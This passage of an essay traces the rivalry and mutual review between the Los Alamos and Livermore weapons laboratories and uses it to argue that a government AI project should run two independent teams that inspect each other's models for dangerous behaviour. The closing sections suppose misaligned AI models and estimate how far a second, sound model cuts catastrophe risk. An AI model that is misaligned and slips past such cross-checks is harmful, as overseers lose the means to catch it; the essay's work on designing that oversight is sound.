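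Supporters of a second laboratory thought that capable competitors would make each other more creative and less prone to groupthink. Opponents, including Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had reason to worry about splitting up the few experienced weapons scientists. Oppenheimer and Dean changed their minds when a cheaper option appeared. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) traces the change to Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory. Lawrence was already building an enormous particle accelerator on a disused naval air station at Livermore, California, and had a group of young physicists who had just made a difficult measurement at a nuclear test. The commission cancelled the accelerator programme in August 1952, but its site and buildings remained.

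Livermore opened that September with 123 people, about 50 of them still in Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. Its first job was to help Los Alamos with diagnostic measurements. Two months later Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, so Livermore can't take credit for the weapon that was the main reason for its founding. The press credited Livermore anyway, which annoyed Los Alamos (Bartman, 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*).

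### Failed tests and a small warhead

Livermore's first nuclear test, on 31 March 1953, was so weak that it left more than half of the tower holding the device standing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002). Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020) explains that Teller had been determined to test a hydride device, in which the uranium is combined with hydrogen. He was in charge of weapons design and could veto any design he disliked, though he never did. More failures followed in 1953 and 1954. Hacker attributes them partly to inexperience, since the designers were trying to rework ideas that Los Alamos had passed over.

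The government kept funding Livermore. By September 1954 the lab had well over a thousand employees, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Its designs began to work in 1955. South Korea's AI contest, which removes a team every six months, would probably have eliminated Livermore before then. Such patience is expensive when the new ideas never work, but a programme meant to produce unusual designs has to allow for some early failures.

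In 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years Livermore could design a one-megaton warhead for a submarine's missile. The warhead would have to be less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon that powerful. The W47 went to sea on Polaris missiles in 1960. Inspectors later found that a safety wire in many of these warheads could become brittle and break, leaving them unable to explode properly, and Livermore had to rebuild them. Most later US strategic weapons used small, light designs descended from the W47. Competition between the laboratories produced a new kind of design and then made the arsenal more uniform, because both had good reason to build on what worked.

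Teller's confidence was less well founded in the 1980s, when Livermore worked on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He told senior officials that the laser was much closer to success than many of his colleagues believed. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, wrote letters to correct him, but the laboratory's director would not send them, and Woodruff resigned from the post. Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Livermore's staff had the expertise to correct Teller but too little freedom to do so, whereas Los Alamos did not answer to Livermore's director.

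Competition for new weapons also did harm outside the laboratories. Markoff (2011), in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, reports the historian Sybil Francis's view that the laboratories' rivalry drove the arms race as much as the Soviet Union did. The two causes are hard to separate because Congress funded the rivalry out of fear of the Soviet Union. But the laboratories earned work and prestige by proposing new warheads, so a second laboratory gave more people an interest in building them.

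### How the laboratories check each other

Until 1992, the final check on a weapon was to explode it. The United States carried out 1,032 tests. The laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions but reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a failed test. After testing stopped, each laboratory had to rely much more on computer simulations, and on the other laboratory to find mistakes in them.

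Since 2008 the director of each laboratory has received an independent assessment of every weapon for which his laboratory is responsible. A team at the other laboratory answers questions chosen by the director, using its own methods and computer models, and reports directly to him. His own designers respond, and he considers both views when he writes his annual assessment of the stockpile. The laboratories share a supercomputer but deliberately keep their simulation codes separate, and they have used different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. Agreement between the laboratories gives them more reason to trust their results. They look for the cause of any differences, and this has settled some old disagreements about plutonium.

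A rival laboratory's review can also be wrong. Livermore reviewers judged Los Alamos's W88 warhead unsafe and advised against building it, but they were mistaken, according to Washington Monthly. Having a second laboratory also doesn't remove the need for outside reviewers. Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, missed a mathematical error in its own reviews. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapon systems found it, according to the National Academies.

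How reviewers report their findings affects how frank people are. In 2006 the two laboratories were competing to design a replacement warhead, a contest the Los Angeles Times described in *Rival U.S. Labs in Arms Race to Build Safer Nuclear Bomb*. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of the officials who would choose the winner. Both designs improved, but the meeting left resentment that the National Academies still detected in 2015. The newer independent assessments are for the director's use and don't determine funding, so neither side loses by admitting a fault. But a director may prefer to ignore bad news. Since 2003 the law has also required "red teams", with members from all three laboratories, to challenge the designers' assumptions.

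The laboratories have become less separate since the Cold War. Scientists and managers move between them, and officials have encouraged them to share codes and methods. Bruce Goodwin, who led Livermore's weapons programme, came from Los Alamos in 1985, according to Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*. Livermore relies on Los Alamos for the plutonium cores and detonators of its latest warhead. Some of this saves money and spreads useful knowledge, but the National Academies reported concern that it could make the reviews less independent. In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately examined the W76 warhead in depth. The laboratories later replaced this method with smaller reviews because it seemed cumbersome, although much of its value came from its thoroughness.

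### Two teams in one AI project

Published plans for a single AI project include only part of this arrangement. The alignment teams that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends could all work on one base model, leaving them no independent model to compare it with. The plan does more for employees who, like Woodruff, disagree with their managers. It draws on the US nuclear regulator's system for technical disputes, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, hears the case.

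An AI version of Los Alamos and Livermore would need two base models, with separate training data and post-training teams. Each team would examine the other's model for dangerous behaviour and report to the project's board without needing its director's permission. Officials should probably require the second team to take a different approach, as they did with Livermore, since two teams of similar researchers could train their models the same way. If the board rewarded teams mainly for capability, it could recreate the race that consolidation was meant to end. It could instead base some of the reward on faults each team finds in the other's model.

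The teams would still share a great deal, probably including chips, security staff, deadlines, published research and much of the same text from the internet. They might also use the same older AI model to write training code or grade answers, so both new models would be shaped by it. In the earlier example, where a sound model usually stops a misaligned one, a fully independent second model cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2.8%. If the two models shared four-fifths of their risk, the risk of catastrophe would fall only to about 8%, a small reduction for the expense of a second team.

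The other main drawback is that two teams would have to split the project's computing power. If the split were equal and the largest training runs were growing fourfold every year, each team would be about six months behind where a single team could have been. That is a serious loss to a government trying to beat China, though a project with three times the computing power of today's largest developer could still give each team one and a half times as much as that developer has. A second team would also mean more employees who could leak the project's methods. But the government could stop both teams with one order, which it can't easily do with rival companies.

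### Who can end the rivalry

Google once had two leading AI groups, whose separate work produced a useful disagreement about method. It started Google Brain in-house in 2011 and bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. By 2022, Google's own researchers had trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but learned from almost twice as much text. DeepMind used Chinchilla to show that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text.

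In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two groups into Google DeepMind to combine their staff and computing power. The merger made commercial sense, and their main joint product, Gemini, became one of the leading model families. But the merger left Google with one line of large models instead of two. No competition authority had a merger to review, because one company already owned both groups. DeepMind had earlier sought more independence from Google and failed to get it.

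A government could combine the teams in its own AI project just as easily, and would be most tempted to when it thought it was losing a race. Livermore survived early failure partly because it had supporters the Atomic Energy Commission could not ignore. Francis's thesis, *Warhead politics*, cites congressional support for competition, an informal rule against duplicating work, and the military's demand for weapons among the pressures that shaped the two laboratories. An AI project's second team would need similar protection, such as its own budget from Congress, a director with a fixed term, and a law requiring the board to publicly explain any decision to merge the teams. Even then, Congress could withdraw the money, as it did from the replacement warhead after both laboratories had worked on it for years.
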